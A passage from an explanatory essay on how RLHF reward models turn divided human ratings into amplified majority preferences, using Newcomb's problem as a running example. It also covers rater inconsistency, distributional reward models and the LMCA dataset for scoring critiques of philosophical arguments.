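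Examples like this seem better suited to changing a model's disposition than its capability. A model that has read most of the published philosophy can probably already imitate a careful adviser when a prompt asks for one. Training on demonstrations could make it reason that way by default. But the model would learn the demonstrators' opinions along with their methods. If ten philosophers wrote all the examples, it would learn where those ten think persuasion turns into manipulation, and low-temperature sampling would favour whatever most of them thought.

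Somebody also has to decide which examples are good enough to include. Carlsmith hopes to get further than imitation by having the best available judges evaluate reasoning as well as write it, since people can sometimes recognize good reasoning they couldn't have produced.

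## Reward models built from raters who disagree

Choosing between two essays takes much less work than writing one, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such choices are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Raters choose between two answers to the same question, and developers fit the reward model to these choices. With essays about Newcomb's problem, many raters will prefer the essay they agree with. The standard method turns disagreement among raters into a small difference between the two essays' scores, and training then makes the difference much larger.

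### From choices to scores

Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). If two answers to the same question have the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ). Only the gap between the scores matters. If the gap is zero, raters choose each answer half the time. If it is 1, they choose the better answer 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time.

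Nobody observes the scores, so developers look for the ones that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If *y*_w is the answer a rater preferred and *y*_l the other one, fitting lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose essay A argues for taking both boxes, essay B argues for taking only box 2, and 60% of raters prefer A. If *d* is the gap in A's favour, the loss on this pair is

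$$-0.6 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.6, so *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. So far nothing has gone wrong. The number 0.41 records the vote accurately, although it contains nothing about why the raters voted as they did.

### How training enlarges a small lead

Next, developers train the language model π to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as, π_ref:

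$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The best possible π has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e* raised to the reward divided by β:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For the two essays, the odds of A against B become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

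With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the odds that the model argues for two-boxing become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model therefore argues for two-boxing 98% of the time, though only 60% of raters preferred it.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same formula and reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the resulting odds when the starting model is equally likely to produce either essay.

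| Raters who prefer A | Odds with β = 0.1 | Odds with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55.6% (philosophers on Newcomb's problem) | 9 to 1 | over 5 billion to 1 |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 80% | about a million to 1 | about 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

This is the same arithmetic as sampling at a low temperature, with β in place of *T*. A user can raise the temperature again, but training builds the effect of β into the model.

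Real training doesn't reach these extremes exactly, since a model can write countless essays and developers often stop early. But *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that stopping early can't entirely remove the bias, because the training target itself is lopsided. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the minority view practically disappears. The paper also shows that the bias persists even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Part of the bias comes from the starting model. If that model favoured essay B by 3 to 1, the trained model would favour A by 19 to 1 instead of 58 to 1, even though the raters' views were the same.

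Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same optimum as training with one, so it amplifies majority preferences just as much.

There is a good argument for amplification. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers. If 60% of raters recognize that 360 has 24 divisors, a model that says so 98% of the time is more accurate than its raters. To apply this argument to Newcomb's problem, a developer would first have to know whether one-boxers or two-boxers are mistaken.

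### Careless raters and convinced ones

The same 60–40 vote can come from different groups of raters. Perhaps everyone would prefer essay A after a careful reading, but the essays are long and each rater picks the wrong one 40% of the time. Or perhaps 60% of the raters are committed two-boxers and 40% committed one-boxers. The fitted reward gap is 0.41 in both cases.

Hiring more raters helps if they are careless, as Condorcet's formula shows. If they are committed to their views, it only gives a more precise estimate of the split between the two camps. The standard error of the 60% falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 raters to half a point with 10,000, but this doesn't help the developer decide what to do with the boxes.

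To tell the two groups apart, a developer could ask the same people again. Careless raters would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and committed ones nearly always would. But the widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.)

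Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to the raters if the raters' errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. Committed one-boxers break the same-distribution condition because they mark down two-boxing essays in particular.

### How a third essay changes the winner

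Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a rating but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be who the rater is, or what the rater took the instructions to mean. They prove that when developers pool ratings with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. For an answer *a* in a set 𝒜, the Borda count is

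$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

This is the average probability that a rater prefers *a* to another answer in the set, counting the comparison of *a* with itself as one half. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

One of their proofs uses an example that amounts to three groups of raters, and the example works just as well with essays. Essays A and B are the same as before, and essay C argues that Newcomb's problem is impossible.

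| Raters | Share | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxers | 60% | A | B | C |
| One-boxers | 30% | B | C | A |
| People who reject the set-up | 10% | C | B | A |

Raters prefer essay A to B and to C by 60–40, and they prefer B to C by 90–10. The Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so the reward model ranks B first, although 60% of the raters put A first.

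In this example, the fitted reward for B is about 0.15 higher than for A. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model is then about 4 times as likely to produce B as A. Without essay C, it would have been 58 times as likely to produce A as B. Adding C, which few raters like, therefore makes the model favour one-boxing, even though no rater's opinion of A or B has changed.

Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the two-boxers pretended to prefer C to B, the counts would be 0.57 for A, 0.53 for C and 0.40 for B, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

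Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on users' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts the poorer students badly. No method that uses only comparisons can reliably avoid this, because the same choices could matter a little or a lot to the people making them.

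Differences in expertise can cause a similar problem. Suppose essay A's argument depends on switching between two senses of "rational", and only one rater in ten notices. The other nine may prefer A because it is better written. The reward model then receives nine votes for A and one against, with no indication that the dissenting rater found a fatal mistake.

### How much raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside cases where raters reported only ties or slight preferences, the paper found conflicting preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer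 while others significantly preferred the other.

Most of these raters weren't making mistakes. In samples of the disagreements, Zhang and colleagues found that answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Other common causes were formatting, unclear requests and literary taste. The samples came from ordinary chatbot requests, such as whether to give someone a gold or a silver necklace, so we can't tell from these figures how often raters would disagree about philosophy. Raters of philosophical essays would presumably disagree about length and format as well as about the boxes.

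Some researchers still treat conflicting labels mainly as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noise in each public dataset, from very little to nearly 50%. It warns that reward models memorize the errors, which the language model then learns to exploit. That can happen, but removing the "noise" would be a mistake wherever it comes from people with different tastes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) distinguishes disagreement from error, but the disagreement it sets out to model is fairly mild. Two raters prefer the same answer, but one calls the rejected answer normal and the other calls it bad. A one-boxer and a two-boxer, by contrast, disagree about which essay is better.

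Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a scale of 0 to 100. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in the PRISM dataset and 36% in the PluriHarms dataset. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

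Ghafouri and colleagues think these two raters illustrate different problems. A greeting gives people little reason to have an opinion, so the first rater probably had none. The second rater could see the neutral answer as balanced or as evasive, and probably saw it differently each time. Of the 44 PRISM cases in which the rated exchange was identical, they attributed 25 to raters having no opinion and 14 to raters constructing an opinion on the spot. They attributed most of the rest to confusion about the task.

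Some of these errors are systematic, so averaging the ratings won't remove them. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether leaving them out would produce a better reward model.

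Their distinction matters for philosophy because a rater may have had a settled view of Newcomb's problem for twenty years but have no view about a case invented last week. Carlsmith most wants AI systems to get judgments on new cases right, and raters are probably also most likely to construct those judgments on the spot.

Repeating a question also misses an important kind of disagreement, in which raters interpret the criterion differently but each may be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who understand "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. "Good philosophy" is at least as ambiguous, since one rater may reward clear premises and another an original question.

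### What reward models do with a divided vote

A reward model could at least show that a question is divisive by giving the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on both datasets and comparing the score gaps for pairs that raters agreed about with the gaps for pairs that they didn't. One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores rated the chosen answer an average of 1.57 points higher when raters agreed, and still rated it 1.34 points higher when they strongly preferred opposite answers.

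They also measured how well the size of the gap separates pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test, and a perfect score is 1. The reward models that give each answer a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice didn't help.

The problem is worse than the 60–40 example suggests, because the score gap in that example matched the split in the vote. A real reward model has to predict scores for pairs it hasn't seen, and in these tests it gave confident predictions whether or not people would have agreed with each other.

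Replacing the human raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. In the same study, a language model judge declared a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs where people agreed and in 73.8% of those where they were divided.

### Whether philosophers are steadier

One option is to hire professional philosophers, who are less likely to miss an equivocation or to vote for an essay just because it is long. But they also have more settled opinions, so adding more raters would probably remove a smaller share of their disagreement.

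Arbitrary factors can influence philosophers' judgments too, though. In experiments published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and it also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second set of experiments, published in 2015, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issues being tested, and asking people to reflect before they answered didn't reduce the effects.

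The order in which raters read two essays can change how strongly the trained model favours one answer. Suppose essay A defends two-boxing, 10% of raters choose whichever essay they read first, and the rest divide 60–40 in favour of A. If everyone reads A first, A wins 64% of the vote. If everyone reads B first, A wins 54%. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model favours two-boxing by about 315 to 1 in the first case and 5 to 1 in the second.

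Developers can fix this problem by choosing the order of the essays at random, so that the effects cancel out and A gets 59%. They can't cancel out the philosophers' convictions this way. Randomizing the order stops the affected philosophers' instability from favouring one essay, but it doesn't give them a stable opinion.

### Scores that record the disagreement

The most direct repair is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*. The probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is

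$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single 60–40 vote isn't enough to fit this model. The vote is consistent with means that are 0.36 apart and standard deviations of 1, or with means that are 3.6 apart and standard deviations of 10. Other comparisons can provide the missing information. In the example with three essays, A gets exactly 60% against both B and C, even though B is far more popular than C. An essay that does equally well against strong and weak opponents is probably one that raters disagree about.

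In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reward models of this general kind scored between 0.55 and 0.65 at identifying divisive pairs, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Even with the extra information, their main version predicted raters' choices about as accurately as the ordinary models did. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work with models that learn from the share of raters who preferred each response.

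A developer then has to decide what to do with the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious approach, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer and judges the answer by the bottom of that range. They trained reward models on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without labels showing which was which, and tested them on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The cautious model did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

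Basing the reward on the low end of the raters' scores makes sense when they disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. It might also suit Carlsmith's example of manipulation, since a developer may want a model to avoid anything that a sizeable minority considers manipulative. But an essay on Newcomb's problem that defends either one-boxing or two-boxing will get low scores from raters who hold the other view. This kind of reward would favour an essay that annoyed nobody, and philosophers had already called earlier models too neutral.

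### A reward model for each school

A developer could instead fit a separate reward model to each camp. Zhang and colleagues mention several attempts to personalize reward models, though these relied on simulated disagreements. Ghafouri and colleagues say that personalizing makes sense only for people with stable preferences. Committed one-boxers and two-boxers probably meet this condition.

Suppose 95% of the two-boxers prefer essay A and 95% of the one-boxers prefer essay B. If each camp has its own reward model, A's reward minus B's is 2.94 in the two-boxers' model and −2.94 in the one-boxers'. If the developer averages the two with a 60% weight on the two-boxers' model, the gap is 0.59 in A's favour. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model favours two-boxing by about 360 to 1. A single reward model fitted to the pooled votes would produce odds of only 38 to 1, so separating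 the camps and averaging their scores makes the amplification worse.

The developer could also use whichever reward model matches the user, so that one-boxers and two-boxers would each read good arguments for their own view. This is reasonable for formatting preferences, but on a philosophical question it would mostly confirm what people already thought.

Separate reward models are more useful for training skill in argument. A model trained on two-boxers' ratings can rank essays that defend one-boxing, and a high score suggests that an essay would impress people who reject its conclusion. That is probably better evidence of a good argument than a high score from the one-boxers' model, though it doesn't show which side is right.

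### Grading competence instead of agreement

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach conclusions the graders share. Like Carlsmith, he thinks people can often recognize better philosophy than they could write, and he gives Derek Parfit's work as an example. He makes an exception for conclusions so wrong that the reasoning must be badly flawed, such as the claim that the Earth is flat.

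Telling raters to do this would surely help, but they might not fully succeed. Judging an argument includes judging whether its premises are plausible, and the two camps disagree about that. Even if the instruction removed four-fifths of the majority's lead, reducing a 60–40 vote to 52–48, a model that started with equal odds would still favour two-boxing after training, by 2 to 1 with β = 0.1 and by about 3,000 to 1 with β = 0.01.

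The exception for absurd conclusions also leaves room for judgment. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that "thirding" is the right answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how confident a person should be that a coin landed heads when the result determines how often she is woken. Many philosophers reject that answer. An equally confident grader might struggle to give full marks to a skilful defence of the opposing view.

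A developer could avoid much of this by asking raters to compare only essays with the same conclusion. A one-boxer who dislikes two essays in favour of taking both boxes can still say which is better argued. But then no comparison would link the two-boxing essays to the one-boxing essays. Adding 10 points to the score of every two-boxing essay would leave the fitting loss unchanged, so the raters' votes would not determine which conclusion scored higher, and the result might be an accident of how the reward model generalizes. The developer would have to subtract the average score for each conclusion from the scores of its essays, which amounts to deciding not to train on conclusions at all.

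A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* points out that analytic philosophers and phenomenologists also disagree about what competence is. The commenter adds that ChatGPT seems analytic by default, which their friends in the continental tradition dislike.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that the plan might not settle anything, because the ideal Kantian may be as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading competence would not show which of them is right. He is still hopeful, because people with enough competence in biology can see that evolution is true, and people with enough competence in philosophy may be able to see that some moral theory is true. If so, highly graded models should start to reach the same conclusions. But models from the same developer might also converge because they share training data or graders.

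### Whether to preserve the disagreement

None of these repairs determines who is right about the boxes, but some preserve the disagreement. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for varied output, so that in theory a 60–40 vote produces a model that answers 60–40. In their experiments, a measure of the mismatch between model and votes fell by 29% for one model and 41% for another, so most of the mismatch remained. Slocum and colleagues control variety and closeness to the starting model separately. Their method worked best somewhere between the usual amplification and exact proportions, perhaps because some of the disagreement in their data was noise.

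Exact proportions are a strange target if the aim is true conclusions. If the majority has a 70% chance of being right, a model that takes its side 60% of the time has a 54% chance of being right, while one that takes its side 98% of the time has about a 69% chance. Amplification improves accuracy whenever the majority is more likely to be right than wrong. However, philosophers and Gardner's readers had opposite majorities, so the developer's confidence would depend a lot on whom they had asked. If the majority were wrong, amplification would also give almost every user the wrong answer.

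Varied answers are more useful when someone can check them. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one method, but only the other method works. A model that always uses the popular method never solves the problem, while a more varied model eventually does. The varied model would also eventually produce the correct argument about Newcomb's problem, but nobody could identify it.

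If the aim is what people would endorse on reflection, the current vote is only a starting point. Carlsmith leaves open whether people would ever agree. Until we know, training a model to abandon the minority view discards a position that people might come to accept. Copying the current proportions forever would be almost as arbitrary, since many of the votes come from people who read quickly or hadn't thought about the question before. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work in voting theory that treats the choice of how to combine preferences as a value judgment, and this applies to copying exact proportions as much as to majority rule.

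A model that gives each answer in proportion to its support may still not inform any particular reader. Someone who asks once about Newcomb's problem gets a confident essay for one side and has no way of knowing that another user got the opposite. It would be more helpful for each answer to explain the disagreement, giving the best argument for each choice and a fair account of how opinion divides.

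Whether training produces two-sided answers depends on the raters. Suppose every rater ranks a two-sided essay below the essay they agree with and above the one they don't. The two-sided essay's Borda count is then 0.5, and with a 60–40 split the majority's essay beats it with 0.57. If a fifth of each camp preferred the two-sided essay to both others, it would come first, with 0.57 against 0.53. Persuading a fifth of raters to value a fair essay over one they agree with seems achievable, especially if the instructions ask for it. The developer would then have to make sure that the model didn't also give two-sided answers to questions with one correct answer, such as how many divisors 360 has.

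## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A two-boxer will probably mark down an essay in favour of taking only box 2. The same reader might still judge fairly how much a particular objection weakens a particular argument. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset on the idea that people can judge philosophical arguments more reliably than conclusions. They hold that judging an argument is easier and less contentious, especially when the judge can see the text it attacks.

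In the main illustration, Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that other things matter besides consequences, and point to trolley cases, in which most people also care how a death comes about. Or he could object that the theory has problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite. People who will never agree on utilitarianism can probably agree that the trolley objection challenges a more central part of the theory, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute because it relies less on intuition. They can also agree that the infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

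Cooper and colleagues admit that rating arguments instead of conclusions is hard to justify in theory, so they appeal to philosophy's track record. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often accept that certain arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is weaker support than it looks, because it is easier to agree that an argument deserves attention than to agree on how good it is. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one-boxers and two-boxers both teach the dominance argument for taking both boxes, though one-boxers think it fails.

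### The dataset

Each item in the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset consists of a position text, a critique that tries to refute it, and ratings of the critique by one or more experts. The September 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 position texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The team adapted 168 of the texts from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote most of another 68, 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and the rest came from other datasets or the team itself.

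Language models also wrote 478 of the critiques, about half. The team had models generate many critiques, asked its best automated judges to rate them, and looked for those on which the judges disagreed. It added some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. This selection process makes the dataset harder for models than a random sample would be.

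Rating a short text and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes on average, though *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of the first release, mentions ratings that took more than half an hour. Raters don't see where a critique came from. If two of them give very different scores, they discuss the reasons, and either may add a revised rating while the original stays on record. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA had grown to 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. At ten minutes each, the ratings would take about 357 hours, or nine working weeks, not counting discussion.

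### What the scores mean

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
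| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

If the product of a critique's centrality and strength is *p*, the critique should lower a fully convinced reader's confidence from 1 to 1 − *p*. In one of the rubric's examples, a position rests on two independent claims, each 50% likely to be true. Either claim would be enough to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion is 75% likely. Refuting one claim lowers that to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique of that claim has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only half refutes the claim, its strength is 0.5, the product is 1/6, and the conclusion drops from 75% to 62.5%.

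Several rules are meant to keep raters' own opinions out of the strength score. Raters imagine a reader who finds the position compelling and hasn't yet thought of any objections, so a familiar objection counts in full. They give a critique little credit for merely expressing disagreement and none for merely citing what most philosophers think. If the position text is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They also give little credit for a point that anyone who wrote the position would already know and accept, such as the bare remark that a policy might have other downsides.

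The overall score starts from the product of centrality and strength. Raters then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

### Two objections to Aunt Dahlia

The argument about Aunt Dahlia is one of the position texts. It claims to derive an "ought", that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, from two descriptive premises about her beliefs. One critique replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. In the same way, "Tom believes that the Earth is flat" makes no claim about the shape of the Earth. A better critique finds the hidden moral claim in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order, gave the two critiques these scores:

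| Score | Blames the first premise | Blames the second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Both critiques conclude that the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought". A rater who graded conclusions would have to give them the same mark, but these raters put them at opposite ends of the scale. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's strongest models in mid-2025, gave the failed critique an overall score of 0.9. In its written reasoning, it noted that the first premise describes a belief, but still counted the "ought" inside the belief as a hidden moral claim.

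The correctness scores are a little odd because the failed critique also correctly states that the argument is valid and that it doesn't bridge the gap. Under the rubric, a score of 0 is only for critiques in which every statement is wrong, although raters are also supposed to give more weight to the errors that matter most to the critique. The strength scores look right, at least for anyone who accepts that the second premise is partly a moral claim. Someone who classes every statement about the truth of beliefs as descriptive, as in the position text, wouldn't give the better critique full marks.

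### Comparing a model with the raters

To test a model, Cooper and colleagues have it rate the same critiques and measure how far its ratings are from the experts'. One of their measures looks only at order. Take two critiques of the same position, *i* and *j*, to which the expert gave overall scores *r*ᵢ > *r*ⱼ, and let r̂ be the model's scores. The loss on this pair is

$$
\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j \end{cases}
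$$

The ranking error is the average penalty over all pairs of critiques for a position, averaged again over all positions. Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0, 0.4 and 1.0, and a model gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95. The model wrongly ranks the worthless critique above the middling one, for a penalty of 0.4, the gap between the expert's scores. It ranks the other two pairs correctly, so its ranking error is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Random guessing would give an average error of about 0.33.

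On the real data, random ratings had an error of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, had an error of 0.080, and GPT-4o, released a year earlier, had an error of 0.146.

The other measure compares the scores themselves. With Δ for the difference between the human's score and the model's, the loss is

$$
0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|
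$$

Opus 4 rated the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia higher than Emery Cooper did, by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness. Measured against Cooper's ratings, its loss was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, while Nguyen's was 0.045. If the human gave a critique a clarity score below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, with equal weight, because the other scores mean little when nobody can understand the critique.

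The formula uses the product of centrality and strength because raters often can't tell which of the two a critique lacks. For example, one critique of a text praising approval voting is that voters still have reasons to vote strategically. One rater gave it 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, and another gave it 0.50 and 0.67. The products are 0.32 and 0.34, so the raters nearly agreed about how much the critique weakened the text's argument.

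The public leaderboard uses a different measure, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The model in the three-critique example would score about 21. A model that gave those critiques 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85 would score 100, even though it rated the worthless one as fairly good, because correlation isn't affected by how generous a rater is or how much of the scale it uses. One reason to use such a measure is that only a few of the leading models of 2025 had a lower squared error than a program that always gave the dataset's average rating of a bit over 0.3.

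### How closely the raters agree

Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, so the simplest check is to compare other people's scores with her original ones. The table shows the results under the longer of the two formulas above, where lower is better, and includes GPT-5's result on the same critiques.

| Rater | Critiques | Loss against Cooper | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
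| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

Cooper's colleagues agreed with her better than GPT-5 did, but their losses were still between two-thirds and four-fifths of the model's.

The team also ran a more thorough test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, and Lukas Gloor and Lukas Finnveden rated some. They scored the critiques without seeing one another's ratings, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings, under instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. The raters' losses against the average of everyone's final ratings ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the meetings and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss against the same average was 0.169.

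These figures slightly understate the humans' losses. If the average includes a rater's own score, as it seems to, then with four raters each person's distance from that average is only three-quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. Correcting for this would raise the final losses to between 0.08 and 0.09, still about half of GPT-5's.

Cooper's scores suggest that some of this disagreement came from carelessness. Her first ratings had a loss of 0.123. Before the meetings, she reviewed most of them with access to the best automated judges' ratings, and her loss fell to 0.077. She thought that rereading helped much more than the automated judges did. So more than a third of her distance from the group seems to have come from mistakes that a careful person can find without discussion. This is encouraging because raters can fix such mistakes by spending more time, which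 would do little to resolve disagreements that come from their convictions.

Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 on the leaderboard, because the human ratings contain errors that no model could predict. If each rating is the critique's real quality plus an independent error, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the share of variation that comes from quality. Since 0.85² is 0.72, a ceiling of 85 means about 28% of the variation comes from error. But "quality" in this calculation includes any bias the raters share.

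In August 2026 the best models were still well below that ceiling, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to start reaching it about a year later. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, on a composite index in which LMCA counts for 60%. The other parts contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least 56. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a ranking error of 0.050 for the slightly older Opus 4.8 in a small separate evaluation. GPT-5 had a higher error of 0.080 in the 2025 paper, but the two tests didn't use the same critiques.

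### What discussion couldn't resolve

Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different ideas about how much detail a critique needs before it refutes anything. Discussion narrowed the great majority to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true came to agree closely on how strong the critique was. This is what the thesis predicts, but it is only one case.

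Three disagreements remained large. One was over a critique of a text whose position is that only interference by others makes people less free, so a lack of money doesn't. According to the critique, it seems strange to call someone born without legs free to walk but someone whose government removed their legs at birth unfree. Four raters gave the critique strengths of 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. A reader who sees an important difference between the two people probably already shares roughly the text's view of freedom. When an argument works by appealing to intuition, judging the argument is therefore almost the same task as judging the conclusion.

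Another of the three was about a proposal that the state make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. According to the critique, people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and planners should not override it even to promote equality. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation must know that it restricts people's choices, and the raters disagreed about whether this meant the proposal already accounted for the objection.

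More context could have prevented some of this. A longer position text might have acknowledged the loss of choice and argued that equality outweighs it, and it would then have been clear that the critique added nothing. Cooper and colleagues take such cases as support for their view that arguments are easier to judge in context.

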